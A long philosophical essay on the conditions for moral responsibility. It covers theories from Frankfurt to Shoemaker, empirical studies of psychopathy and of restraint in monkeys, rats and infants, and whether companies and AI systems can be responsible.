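In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) looked for the difference between persons and other creatures in the structure of a person's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it. Frankfurt gives more importance to second-order *volitions*, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act.

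Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates it, fights it and always loses. He can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Another is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He could not have resisted, but he takes the drug freely, and Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for taking it. The third doesn't care either way. He may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants this craving to move him. Frankfurt calls someone like this a wanton. He counts all very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons, and perhaps some adults.

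If Carl is proud of being ruthless, he endorses the desire that moved him and resembles the willing addict. If he takes what he wants without ever considering which desires to act on, he is a wanton. Some philosophers who built on Frankfurt's work hold that people are responsible only for what comes from their real selves, so on their view a wanton Carl might not be responsible for the push. Frankfurt himself did not say that wantons are never responsible.

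Frankfurt's account seems to excuse unreflective people too easily. People blame one another for carelessness, even though it often reflects nothing the careless person endorses. They also give Huckleberry Finn credit for helping Jim escape from slavery, even though Huck sincerely believes he is doing wrong. The account also gives other people no role. Frankfurt himself notes that second-order volitions need not express a moral view and may be capricious. A hermit who cared only that his passion for chess should stay stronger than his taste for brandy would qualify as a person, even if he had no idea how to treat anyone else.

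### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look at the process that produces an act, which they call its mechanism. Carl's mechanism is ordinary practical reasoning. He wanted money, saw a chance and took it. To find out whether he is responsible, we keep the mechanism the same and imagine giving him different reasons.

Receptivity is the ability to recognise the reasons that exist, and reactivity is the ability to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity. An agent's receptivity must be regular, meaning that the reasons she would recognise form an intelligible pattern. Someone who would see a £50 fine as a reason not to park on the pavement, but not a £500 fine, does not understand how fines work. Reactivity can be weak. There need only be one possible situation in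 which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Weak-willed people are therefore still responsible, such as a gambler who knows he should stop and carries on.

Fischer and Ravizza's requirement for reactivity may be too weak. They hold that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any other. Alfred Mele imagined a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that only a fire would drive him out of his house. It is hard to believe that this man could react to any other reason, and it would be unfair to blame him for missing a wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a fire would set off a different mechanism, but their view would then depend heavily on how we tell mechanisms apart.

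Carl responds very well to reasons that concern himself. He would not have pushed his neighbour for her bag if a police officer had been on the landing, or if the bag had contained only £9. If responding to such reasons were enough for responsibility, a dog that behaves well for biscuits would nearly qualify. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that an agent be able to recognise some moral reasons. Carl need not act on them, but he must be able to see that breaking his neighbour's hip is a reason not to push her, regardless of the consequences for himself.

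### The dictator's son

A person can reflect on his desires, endorse them and still be badly wrong about right and wrong. Susan Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, gives the example of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his boyhood with his father and comes to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim, and when he reflects on whether he wants to be this sort of person, he decides that he does. He meets Frankfurt's conditions, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

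Wolf adds sanity, a condition borrowed from criminal law, to the requirements for responsibility. She does not require people to have created their own characters, which nobody has done. A responsible person's desires must govern her actions, her deeper self must govern those desires, and that deeper self must be able to know right from wrong. Wolf extends this reasoning to slaveholders and Nazis, who she argues were not fully responsible to the extent that their societies gave them mistaken values they could not help having.

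Faraci and Shoemaker found that their students resisted Wolf's verdict on JoJo, so they ran a survey. They split ninety students at an American university into three groups of thirty, gave each group a different version of the story, and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when it included his childhood in a country cut off from the outside world. In the third version, JoJo also spent a year abroad and saw leaders treating people with respect. The average for that version was 4.93, which was not significantly different from the second.

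Everyone who read the second version thought JoJo was at least partly blameworthy, so Wolf cannot assume that people share her intuition. But his childhood did reduce how much they blamed him, and a year abroad did not raise it again. This would make sense if the students thought his upbringing had damaged his ability to learn right from wrong. Faraci and Shoemaker prefer to say that JoJo doesn't know ill will is wrong, rather than that he can't know it. They suggest that the harder it would have been for him to find out, the less he is to blame. The survey was too small to decide between these explanations, and even a much larger one would only measure what people think about JoJo.

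Unlike JoJo, who has the wrong values, Carl grew up among people who told him that hurting others was wrong. He can repeat the lesson, but he may treat it as other people's rule. On Wolf's account, Carl is responsible if he *could* have appreciated what was wrong with the push, even though he ignored it. If he could not, he is no more responsible than JoJo.

### Being someone others can make demands of

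You will resent a man who treads on your hand out of contempt, but not one who does it while trying to help you, though it may hurt just as much. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Peter Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that others show us. We feel indignation when the victim is someone else, and guilt when we have failed somebody. All these feelings rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

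Excuses such as "he didn't realise" and "he was pushed" leave this demand in place, as did the threat that excused the clerk at the safe. Pleas such as "he's only a child" and "he's deluded" exempt the agent, so we stop making the demand of him, wholly or in part. Strawson calls our ordinary way of relating to adults the participant attitude, because we are taking part in a relationship with them. We take the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt, and think about how to manage, treat, train or avoid him. Strawson says we can fight such a person but can't really quarrel with him.

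Someone who is exempt from blame can still be restrained. Carl's neighbour could stop resenting him and still want the police to keep him away from her. An exempt person also keeps his moral standing, since he can still be wronged. Exemption can be partial. Strawson thought that parents have to treat growing children with a changing mixture of the two attitudes, and that what begins as a rehearsal of blame gradually becomes real blame. People also sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults, out of curiosity or because they need a rest from them, so taking it does not show that the other person lacks anything needed for responsibility.

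Strawson held that someone with no moral sense, who could never feel guilt or obligation, is to that extent not a member of the moral community, and so is exempt from responsibility. But it is not obvious why a lack of guilt should exempt anybody, and Beglin (2024) notes in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility* that philosophers widely regard Strawson's account of the participant attitude as incomplete at best. Fischer and Ravizza, quoted in Shoemaker (2017), say that Strawson risks confusing being responsible with being held responsible. For example, if a society never held women responsible for their actions, it would be mistaken, because they would still be responsible.

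According to Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025), philosophers have typically described disability, especially neurological disability, as a full or partial absence of responsible agency. Exempting people from responsibility can be bad for them. Hanna Pickard, whose work Behdadi discusses in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, recommends that clinicians treat people with "disorders of agency" as responsible without blaming them, because this may help them gain more control.

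Gary Watson thought that exemptions exist because blame is a form of communication, which is out of place when the person blamed cannot understand it. Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, quotes his remark that responsibility is a three-part relationship, in which someone is responsible *to* others *for* something. A person who resents a wrongdoer implicitly asks him to acknowledge what he has done, and someone who could hear this only as a threat has not understood it.

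Stephen Darwall developed a similar idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could point out that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to stop it, which would be a reason for anyone who could move the man's foot. Or you could demand that he get off, which gives him a reason because you have the authority to demand it. Darwall thinks the man is accountable to you only if he can accept your authority and make the same demand of himself. He must also be able to make demands of others, since you both rely on the same kind of authority.

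Hardened criminals are not exempt on these accounts, because they can understand a moral demand and refuse it. Carl is exempt only if moral demands mean nothing to him beyond the prospect of getting into trouble. Watson, who wrote about psychopathy, thought that people wholly without moral concern can be cruel and malicious without being accountable for it.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Watson's view sounds contradictory only if there is a single kind of responsibility. He had already distinguished judging the faults that an act reveals from holding someone to a demand. David Shoemaker went further in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), arguing that a complete theory needs three kinds of responsibility. Each kind concerns a different quality of a person's will, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book, *Responsibility from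 the Margins*.

Attributability concerns character. A mean remark is attributable to someone if it shows that she is mean, and we may think less of her for it. Answerability concerns judgement. We can sensibly ask a person why she did one thing rather than another if she can weigh reasons for and against her options. Accountability, which Shoemaker uses in a narrower sense than usual, concerns regard for others. An accountable person is a fit target of anger when she fails to take others seriously.

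A being can be responsible in one of these ways without being responsible in another. A mother may go on loving a son who has committed dreadful crimes, even though she thinks she has no reason to love him and perhaps good reason to stop. Her love is attributable to her because it reveals something deep about who she is, but she is not answerable for it because it does not depend on her judgement. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may find it hard to compare complicated options, yet notice at once when he has upset someone and be sorry for it. He may be less answerable than most people for a bad decision but still accountable for an unkind one.

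Carl's act is attributable to him because it shows that he is greedy and callous. He is also answerable for it, because he can explain why he pushed his neighbour instead of picking her pocket, and we can tell him it was a bad choice. But if he cannot see her suffering as a reason for him to do anything, he is not accountable in Shoemaker's sense.

Replying to Shoemaker, Angela Smith (2012) defends a unified account of responsibility. She thinks that being responsible for something means being open to a demand to justify it. Carl seems plainly responsible on this view, since the push reflected his judgement that £900 mattered more than his neighbour's hip. Meyer (2016) also treats answerability as central, but uses the case of psychopathy to argue that a person can be responsible in one way and not in another.

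Smith is right that Carl's judgement about his neighbour is ugly, but that may not be enough to make anger appropriate. Suppose aliens arrived who could perceive that walking on grass wrongs the grass. We could learn which lawns they minded us walking on, but we would have no idea what was wrong with it. They might find us appalling and fence off the grass, but it is hard to believe that we would be showing contempt for it. If Carl understands his neighbour's claims no better than we would understand the grass's, Shoemaker's verdict seems better than Smith's.

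### What people with psychopathy understand

Whether anyone is that blind is an empirical question. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair compared the moral understanding of ten offenders with psychopathy and ten without. He described moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class, and asked whether each would be acceptable if those in charge allowed it. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would not. The offenders with psychopathy did not draw this distinction, and they referred less often to the victim's welfare when explaining their answers. This supports exempting Carl on Wolf's account and on Fischer and Ravizza's. But the offenders with psychopathy said that *both* kinds of act would still be wrong, perhaps because they wanted to look reformed.

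In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of the test designed to make such strategic answers less useful. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong. Maaike Cima and colleagues had drawn a bolder conclusion in the title of their 2010 paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, after finding that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

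These results make it harder to exempt Carl for not knowing that the push was wrong, but they are weaker evidence that he could appreciate *why* it was wrong. A colour-blind driver can obey traffic lights by remembering that red is at the top, and a person might sort offences correctly in a similar way.

In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues addressed this question more directly by scanning the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched films of hands touching each other affectionately, painfully and in other ways. The offenders showed weaker activity in the regions that respond when a person has the same experiences. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference shrank considerably. If that is typical, people with psychopathy can share others' feelings but do not do so automatically. Carl would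 then be at least partly accountable under Watson's, Darwall's and Shoemaker's theories, since he could have attended to his neighbour and didn't. But the study was small, and activity in these regions does not show that a person takes someone else's pain as a reason.

There is also evidence about reactivity from a study by Joseph Newman and colleagues (1987), in which prisoners played a card game where winning cards became steadily rarer. Those with psychopathy kept playing for too long and lost more money, but not when the game made them pause and look at their results after each card. When they are intent on a reward, they seem to miss even reasons that concern themselves. This might lessen their blame for suddenly grabbing money from an open till, but it does little to lessen Carl's, because he waited for the stairwell to empty.

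We therefore cannot tell from the diagnosis alone whether Carl is responsible. Two people can get the same score on Hare's checklist with different combinations of traits, and perhaps only one of them can take another person's pain seriously when he tries.

### The least and the most a being could need

The least demanding defensible conditions for responsibility are that a being pursues goals, can recognise that what it is about to do would hurt someone, and can sometimes hold back for that reason. Without the last condition, the cat would count as responsible. A being need not reflect on its desires, feel guilty or explain itself. Some animals that act from concern for others may come close to meeting these conditions. Carl probably meets them, though it is uncertain whether he could ever hold back for his neighbour's sake rather than his own.

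The most demanding set of conditions requires a being to have second-order volitions, regularly grasp moral reasons and be able to act on them reliably. The being must also have enough empathy to see why those reasons matter, and be able to accept moral demands and make them of others and itself. Most adults can do all this at their best, but Carl probably cannot do it reliably. The drawback of this set is that the less a person cares about others, the more easily he escapes blame, so a defender has to distinguish someone who cannot care from someone who will not.

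Some philosophers would add that the agent must have been able to do otherwise in a sense that rules out determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Peter van Inwagen imagines a judge who could spare a prisoner by raising his hand but leaves it down. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge was born, together with the laws of physics, entails that his hand stays down. He could have raised it only if he had the power to make a truth about that past or a law of physics false, and nobody has that power. Frankfurt would deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, as his example of the willing addict shows. The condition also would not help to decide which beings are responsible, since, as Strawson points out, it would be grotesque to think that children grow up by gradually escaping from determinism.

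Different sets of conditions can suit different purposes. The least demanding set is a reasonable test of whether a being has duties, because a being that can notice a harm and stop for that reason can do what duties require. Resentment calls for more demanding conditions, because to resent someone is to demand that they acknowledge the wrong. If Carl could have held back for his neighbour's sake, he had a duty not to push her. Whether she should resent him or merely keep away from him depends on how much of her complaint he could ever understand.

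## Evidence of restraint toward others in animals and infants

Nobody can be sure whether Carl could have held back for his neighbour's sake. Asking him wouldn't settle it, because people can say whatever makes them look good. Monkeys, rats and babies can't explain their reasons, so psychologists test whether they care about others by giving them a choice and watching what they do. The psychologists then have to rule out less flattering explanations, which has proved much harder.

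### Monkeys that went hungry

*"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, published in 1964 by Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris, describes an experiment in which fifteen monkeys learned to pull two chains for food, each in response to a different colour of light. The experimenters then placed a second monkey in view behind a one-way mirror and wired one chain so that pulling it also gave that monkey a painful shock. Ten of the fifteen came to prefer the harmless chain, although this halved their food. Of the other five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve.

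The monkeys held back more often if they knew the animal behind the mirror, or if they had received shocks in its place. Their age, sex, size and rank made no clear difference. Sights seemed to affect them more than sounds.

The ten monkeys that switched chains are better evidence of concern than the one people tend to remember, which refused both chains for twelve days. A monkey that wanted only to spare the other a shock could have pulled the harmless chain and kept eating, so refusing both looks more like fear of the whole apparatus. Fear might also explain the ten that switched. A monkey that remembers its own shocks may be frightened when it sees another monkey jump and grimace, and may avoid the chain that causes this.

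### Rats and the lever that hurts a neighbour

Discover's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail* reports that the psychologist Russell Church wired a rat's food lever to the floor of another rat's cage, and that the first rat gave up its food once it saw what was happening. But in his own summary, in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, Church (1959) reported that the rats soon got used to their neighbour's pain and went on pressing. He then gave some of them six one-second shocks, each after another rat had been receiving shocks for thirty seconds. After that, they pressed far less while a neighbour was in pain, and a weaker effect remained ten days later. Rats that received shocks unconnected with a neighbour's pain slowed down less, and rats that received none did not slow down.

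The obvious explanation is that the rats had learned to treat another rat's squeals as a warning. A dog that has learned that a bell comes before a shock will also cower at the bell, out of fear for itself. Church himself treated the drop in pressing as a measure of anxiety.

*Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* divides the possible explanations of such results into social ones, in which the rat wants to reduce the other's distress, and nonsocial ones, in which the other rat affects it much as a lamp or a buzzer might. In 1963 J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley tested this by letting rats press a bar to turn off a recording. The rats pressed to stop another rat's squeals, but they pressed even more to stop white noise.

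A more recent experiment addresses some of these problems. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) gave male and female rats two levers that supplied the same amount of food. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers wired that lever to also shock a rat in the next compartment. On average the rats then used their preferred lever less, although some changed much more than others. The rat's own action caused the harm, and it could avoid causing it by pressing the other lever, which gave just as much food. It made no difference whether the two rats knew each other. Rats that had felt shocks themselves held back more, as Church's rats and Masserman's monkeys had done.

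The rats still avoided the harmful lever when it gave two pellets of food and the harmless one gave a single pellet, but not when it gave three. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later version by Hess and colleagues, in which rats could avoid shocking their neighbour only by going without food. Female rats tended to give more shocks than males, whereas the earlier experiment had found no difference between the sexes.

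Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also used a drug to switch off part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Rats need this brain region to become afraid when another rat is afraid, and it is active in people who feel empathy for someone in pain. The rats became less reluctant to harm their neighbours. They could change their behaviour as flexibly as before, so the drug had not simply left them stuck in a habit.

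This is good evidence that the rats held back because their neighbour's distress spread to them, but it doesn't show whether they did so for the neighbour's sake. Christian Keysers, who worked on the experiment, said in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that he did not know whether the rats' motive was selfish or altruistic, and that the same is often true of people who do good deeds. He is right about people, but we have other evidence that some people act for the sake of others, while our only evidence of the rats' motives is the choices they made.

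### Freeing a trapped companion

Freeing another rat takes more than avoiding a lever. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat into an arena where its cagemate was shut in a narrow plastic tube. Only the free rat could open the door, and it had to work out how. Each rat had an hour a day for twelve days, and twenty-three of thirty learned to free their cagemate. Only five of forty learned to open the door in control groups, such as those where the tube was empty or held a toy rat.

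In another test, the rats had a second tube with five chocolate chips in it. They usually opened both tubes and left their companion about one and a half chips on average, although a rat on its own ate nearly all the chips.

Bartal and her colleagues thought the rats acted from empathy. A simpler explanation is that they wanted company. The researchers had tested this by rearranging the arena so that the door let the trapped rat out into a separate space, and the free rats kept opening it. But they had already learned to open the door when doing so brought them a companion, and may have continued from habit.

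Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) therefore reversed the order. Their rats showed little sign of learning to open the door when doing so only released the other rat into a separate compartment, but opened it readily once it led to contact. This is a serious objection to the original interpretation, though the prospect of company does not explain every case. In a 2020 experiment by Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel, rats learned to pull a chain that let a companion out of a pool of water, even though a barrier kept the two animals apart.

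Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, taught rats to open the door of a tube, then compared how quickly they opened it in different conditions. The rats opened it more often and sooner for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but were even keener to open it when the tube held food. Rodents may also find the equipment itself interesting, as suggested by the title of a 2019 study of mice, *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool*.

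Rats may open the door for several reasons at once, just as a man who visits his lonely aunt may enjoy her company and also want her to be less lonely. The experiments can show that company would be enough to make a rat open the door, but that doesn't rule out other motives.

### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom studied babies too young to do much helping or harming themselves. The babies watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed it up, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered each baby a choice between the helper and the hinderer. All twelve six-month-olds reached for the helper, as did fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds.

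Babies showed no such preference when the shape on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself. In a further test with a neutral character, seven of eight babies at each age preferred the helper to the neutral character, and seven of eight preferred the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering. Goldman, in *Origins of morality puppet show style*, quotes the researchers' claim that these preferences have one crucial component of a real moral judgement, because the babies had no stake in what happened to the climber.

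Damian Scarf and colleagues objected in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and babies may just like bouncing. When they made the climber bounce after the hinderer pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer. But their climber's eyes were not fixed on the top of the hill, so the babies may not have understood that it wanted to get there.

The largest test of the original finding is ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories on five continents used the same procedure. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results for 567 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49 per cent of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper, which is about what chance would produce. Among those who saw an object with no eyes go up and down the hill, about 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up.

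In 2007, 26 of 28 babies had chosen the helper. A real preference that strong would be very unlikely to disappear in a sample as large as the later study's, so the original result was probably much too high, at least for this puppet show. The babies in the later study watched a recording, which might have held their attention less well than a live performance. Other experiments with different puppet shows have also found a preference for helpers, and a 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian estimated that roughly two babies in three choose the helper. But many of those experiments were small too, and journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect. It is still uncertain whether babies under one prefer those who help.

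Even the original result would have been little evidence of restraint, because a baby who reaches for a helpful triangle has not held back from hurting anyone and may simply want the more promising playmate. Audun Dahl (2016) found that children in their second year often hit, bit or kicked people who had not provoked them, without seeming upset, and that this became less common after about eighteen months. Helping is well under way by that age, so the same child can apparently be eager to help people and still hurt them unprovoked. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 22 of 24 eighteen-month-olds helped a stranger at least once, for example by handing back a clothes peg that he had dropped and could not reach.

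### Rowlands's moral subjects

If some of the monkeys spared the other animal because the shocks hurt it, they had a moral reason for what they did, but it would be odd to thank them or to put the others on trial. In IAI's interview *Animal Morality*, Mark Rowlands recalls that medieval courts tried animals and sometimes executed them. He considers this silly and thinks most people now do too.

The division into moral agents and moral patients has no category for such a monkey. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) adds the category of moral subjects, beings whose actions are at least sometimes motivated by moral considerations, whether or not they are accountable. In IAI's *Can animals be moral?*, his examples include the monkey that went hungry for twelve days, a dog that dragged an injured dog out of traffic and an elephant called Grace that tried to help the dying matriarch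 of another family.

Rowlands argues that emotions can let an elephant act for a moral reason, even though it cannot think that suffering is bad. If you are indignant with a waiter for insulting your friend, your indignation makes sense only if the waiter did something wrong, but you need not say this to yourself or have a theory of what wrong means. Similarly, Grace's compassion would make sense only if the matriarch's suffering were bad, but she can feel it without being able to think about badness. For Rowlands, a moral subject is reliably sensitive to features like suffering that make a situation good or bad, and its emotions move it to act accordingly.

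The philosopher Tom Sorell is sceptical that animals act from moral motives. In IAI's *Sorell vs Rowlands*, he points out that an action can prevent harm without being done *because* it prevents harm, and morality requires the right reason as well as the right result. He thinks reasons of the right kind must actually produce the behaviour, though the agent need not describe it in moral terms. Rowlands agrees that the motive matters, but the two differ over whether any animal has it.

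### Stepping back from a motive

A more ambitious objection, with roots in Kant, is that although Grace felt for the matriarch, her feeling did not give her a moral reason. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. Christine Korsgaard thinks we are subject to moral norms only because we have this ability. On this view, animals lack it and are what Frankfurt calls wantons, moved by whichever impulse is strongest.

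Rowlands reconstructs the argument that animals' motives, however kind, are not moral. On this argument, a motive is moral only if its owner ought to act on it or resist it, and nobody ought to do something outside their control. Controlling a motive requires the ability to examine it, and animals cannot examine theirs.

He disputes the step about control. If a person's desires can control him, his thoughts about those desires could too. Someone who reflects on his wish for revenge may approve of it because he is furious. If he must also examine that approval before he can control it, he will need a third thought, then a fourth, and so on without end. Reflection may well help people control themselves, but not simply because it is thought about other thoughts.

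He also imagines a man called Myshkin, after the gentle prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin is glad when others are happy and sorry when they suffer, and he does what he can for them, but he never examines these feelings. If Myshkin helps a lost child because she is frightened, it would be perverse to say that he has no moral reason to help unless he first considers whether his sympathy is justified.

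This seems right about kindness. A person doesn't need to check her motives before catching a falling toddler, and stopping to do so would, if anything, be a fault. But the objection has more force when sympathy is a poor guide. A judge who feels sorry for a charming defendant can notice that his charm is irrelevant to the case. A being that can't correct its sympathies can still act for a moral reason when they happen to be right, but it can't discover when they are wrong. That is a good reason to doubt that such a being is accountable, though Rowlands never claimed it was. It is only a weak reason to deny that the being sometimes acts out of concern.

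Rowlands also faces an objection from the opposite direction. If reactive attitudes respond to the good or ill will that others show us, as Strawson held, and some monkeys show goodwill, then those monkeys seem to be fit targets of gratitude. Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability suggests an answer. A monkey's restraint may be attributable to it, because the restraint shows what the monkey cares about, even though the monkey is neither answerable nor accountable for it. One monkey may then be kinder than another without the less kind one deserving blame.

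### Distress at another's distress

An even simpler explanation is that the animals merely find another's distress unpleasant and act to stop their own discomfort. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* infers from Church's result only that rats find another rat's pain aversive. Such aversion doesn't require concern for the one suffering, as when a man crosses the road to avoid seeing a beggar.

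Researchers often attribute the rats' behaviour to empathy, but the word covers several abilities. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* uses a definition with three parts: sharing another's emotion, assessing the reasons for it, and taking the other's perspective. A rat that becomes afraid because its neighbour is afraid has the first ability, but it could have this without understanding that the neighbour is the one in trouble, much as babies on a maternity ward will cry when they hear another baby crying.

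Psychologists can test whether people help out of concern for someone or to relieve their own discomfort by giving them an easy way to leave. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a woman called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. If they refused, some could leave soon and others would have to keep watching. Among students who believed Elaine was unlike them, seven of eleven volunteered when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only two of eleven did when they could leave. Most of those who believed she was like them volunteered either way, including ten of the eleven who could have left. Their own discomfort can't easily explain that, because leaving would have ended it without their having to take the shocks.

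The rats in the lever experiments had no such escape, so they would have changed levers whether they wanted to help their neighbour or only wanted the disturbance to stop. The monkeys' behaviour is slightly harder to explain away, because a monkey that minded only the sight of the shocks could have pulled the chain and turned its back, though it might not have thought of this.

Drug evidence favours the simpler explanation, that rats help to relieve their own distress, but not decisively. When Bartal and colleagues (2016) gave rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety, the rats kept opening tubes for chocolate but mostly stopped opening them for a trapped companion. Distress therefore seems to be part of what makes rats help, but it may be part of what makes people help too. A mother who hears her child scream is distressed *about the child*, and she would not feel that earplugs had solved the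 problem. We still need to know whether a rat would be satisfied if it could block out its companion's distress.

According to a review of Rowlands's book *Can Animals Be Moral?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this question depends on how we interpret the evidence we already have, not on gathering more. That seems too pessimistic about experiments. If monkeys or rats regularly passed up an easy escape to spare a stranger, with no prospect of company, the simpler explanation would be much less plausible. Philosophers would still have to decide whether concern for the stranger counted as a moral reason, but there would be less doubt that the animals had such concern.

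### From concern to duty

Many animals find another's distress hard to bear, and some will give up food or make an effort to end it. A reasonable guess, particularly about monkeys, is that this sometimes reflects concern for the other animal. There is more evidence for rats, but it is easier to explain in other ways. The evidence for babies in their first year is the weakest.

If the guess is right, some animals come close to the least demanding conditions for having duties, since they can sometimes hold back because an act would hurt someone. But a duty remains even when concern is too weak to prevent the harm. The rats stopped sparing their neighbours when the harmful lever gave three times as much food. People can also be paid to hurt a stranger, but someone who takes the bribe can recognise that the stranger still had a claim on her, and may feel guilty. Nothing in the experiments suggests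 that the rats thought they had failed their neighbours.

A being might still have a duty that it cannot recognise as one. A four-year-old who stops pulling the cat's tail because it hurts the cat is doing what she ought to do, but she may not yet know that she would owe this to the cat even on a day when she felt less kind. Her parents tell her so, and in time she can tell herself. Three of Masserman's fifteen monkeys neither came to prefer the harmless chain nor stopped pulling. If they knew that they were hurting the other monkey and could have stopped for its sake, the least demanding account implies that they did something wrong. Rowlands would say only that they lacked a good motive, because nobody could have explained to them why their behaviour was wrong.

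## Whether companies and AI systems can be responsible without feeling

A monkey may feel for its neighbour without any idea that it owes the neighbour something. Companies and AI systems raise the opposite problem. A company can adopt a safety policy, explain it to a regulator and apologise for breaking it, and a chatbot can explain why Carl should not have pushed his neighbour down the stairs, but most people assume that neither feels anything. If responsibility only requires recognising reasons that concern others and acting on them, the lack of feeling might not matter.

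### When a group is responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit make the best-known case for holding companies responsible in *Group Agency* (2011). They set three conditions, which would apply equally to a person. The group must face a significant choice, where it could do something good or bad. It must be able to judge what is at stake, which takes understanding and access to the evidence. It must also have the control needed to choose between its options.

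Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, applies these conditions to Volkswagen, which deliberately broke emissions laws. The choice was significant because extra pollution harms other people. Volkswagen understood that harm, knew the law and could have obeyed it, so it seems blameworthy.

But perhaps "Volkswagen understood" only means that certain engineers and managers understood, so List and Pettit need to show that a company can make judgements of its own.

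### Three owners and a safety device

Pettit's example is a small firm whose three owners also work there. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that would protect them from electric shocks. Each thinks the firm should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and they could bear the loss of pay.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Should the firm buy it? |
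|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Bob** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Clare** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ann, Bob and Clare are each consistent, but a firm that went with the majority on every question would accept all three reasons for buying the device and still refuse to buy it. If a safety inspector asked why, nobody could give an answer on the firm's behalf that fitted its other views.

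The owners can avoid this by voting only on the first three questions and deriving the fourth answer from those. The firm will then buy the device, even though every owner thinks it should not. The firm's judgement about the purchase is therefore not simply what its members think about it. Pettit concludes that groups that reason this way have, in a modest sense, minds of their own.

The firm's judgement in this example still depends entirely on its owners' answers to the three questions and their agreement to be bound by those answers. If Bob also came to think that the danger was slight, the firm's view would change too. List and Pettit accept this, and deny only that we can work out a group's judgement on a question by counting its members' judgements on the same question.

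A critic can therefore reply that only the members are responsible. Suppose the owners voted directly on the purchase and rejected it, and an apprentice then died of a shock. We could blame Ann for dismissing the danger, Bob for misjudging the device and Clare for putting her pay first, and perhaps all three for how they voted. It isn't clear what else the firm would have to answer for. According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, a 2012 discussion of their book, List and Pettit hold that good explanations of what groups do should not appeal to forces beyond the attitudes and behaviour of individuals. But if the owners' actions bring about everything that happens, the firm seems to have nothing to control.

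Pettit answers with an analogy to water boiling in a sealed flask, which will eventually crack. A particular molecule strikes the glass at the moment it cracks, but because the water was boiling, some molecule was almost certain to. Similarly, when a firm decides to buy a device, someone will place the order, even if the usual clerk is ill. The decision explains why the order went out, whoever sent it. A critic may still say that, just as "the water was boiling" only summarises what the molecules were doing, "the firm decided" only summarises what its people were doing.

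The critic's position is harder to defend if the owners made honest mistakes. Suppose the danger was serious, the device would have worked and the owners could have afforded it. Then each owner was wrong about exactly one of these points, perhaps for an understandable reason, while the majority was right about all three. Given their own beliefs, none of the owners had good enough grounds to buy the device, but the firm did. We can still blame the owners for a bad voting procedure, but only if they should have foreseen the problem.

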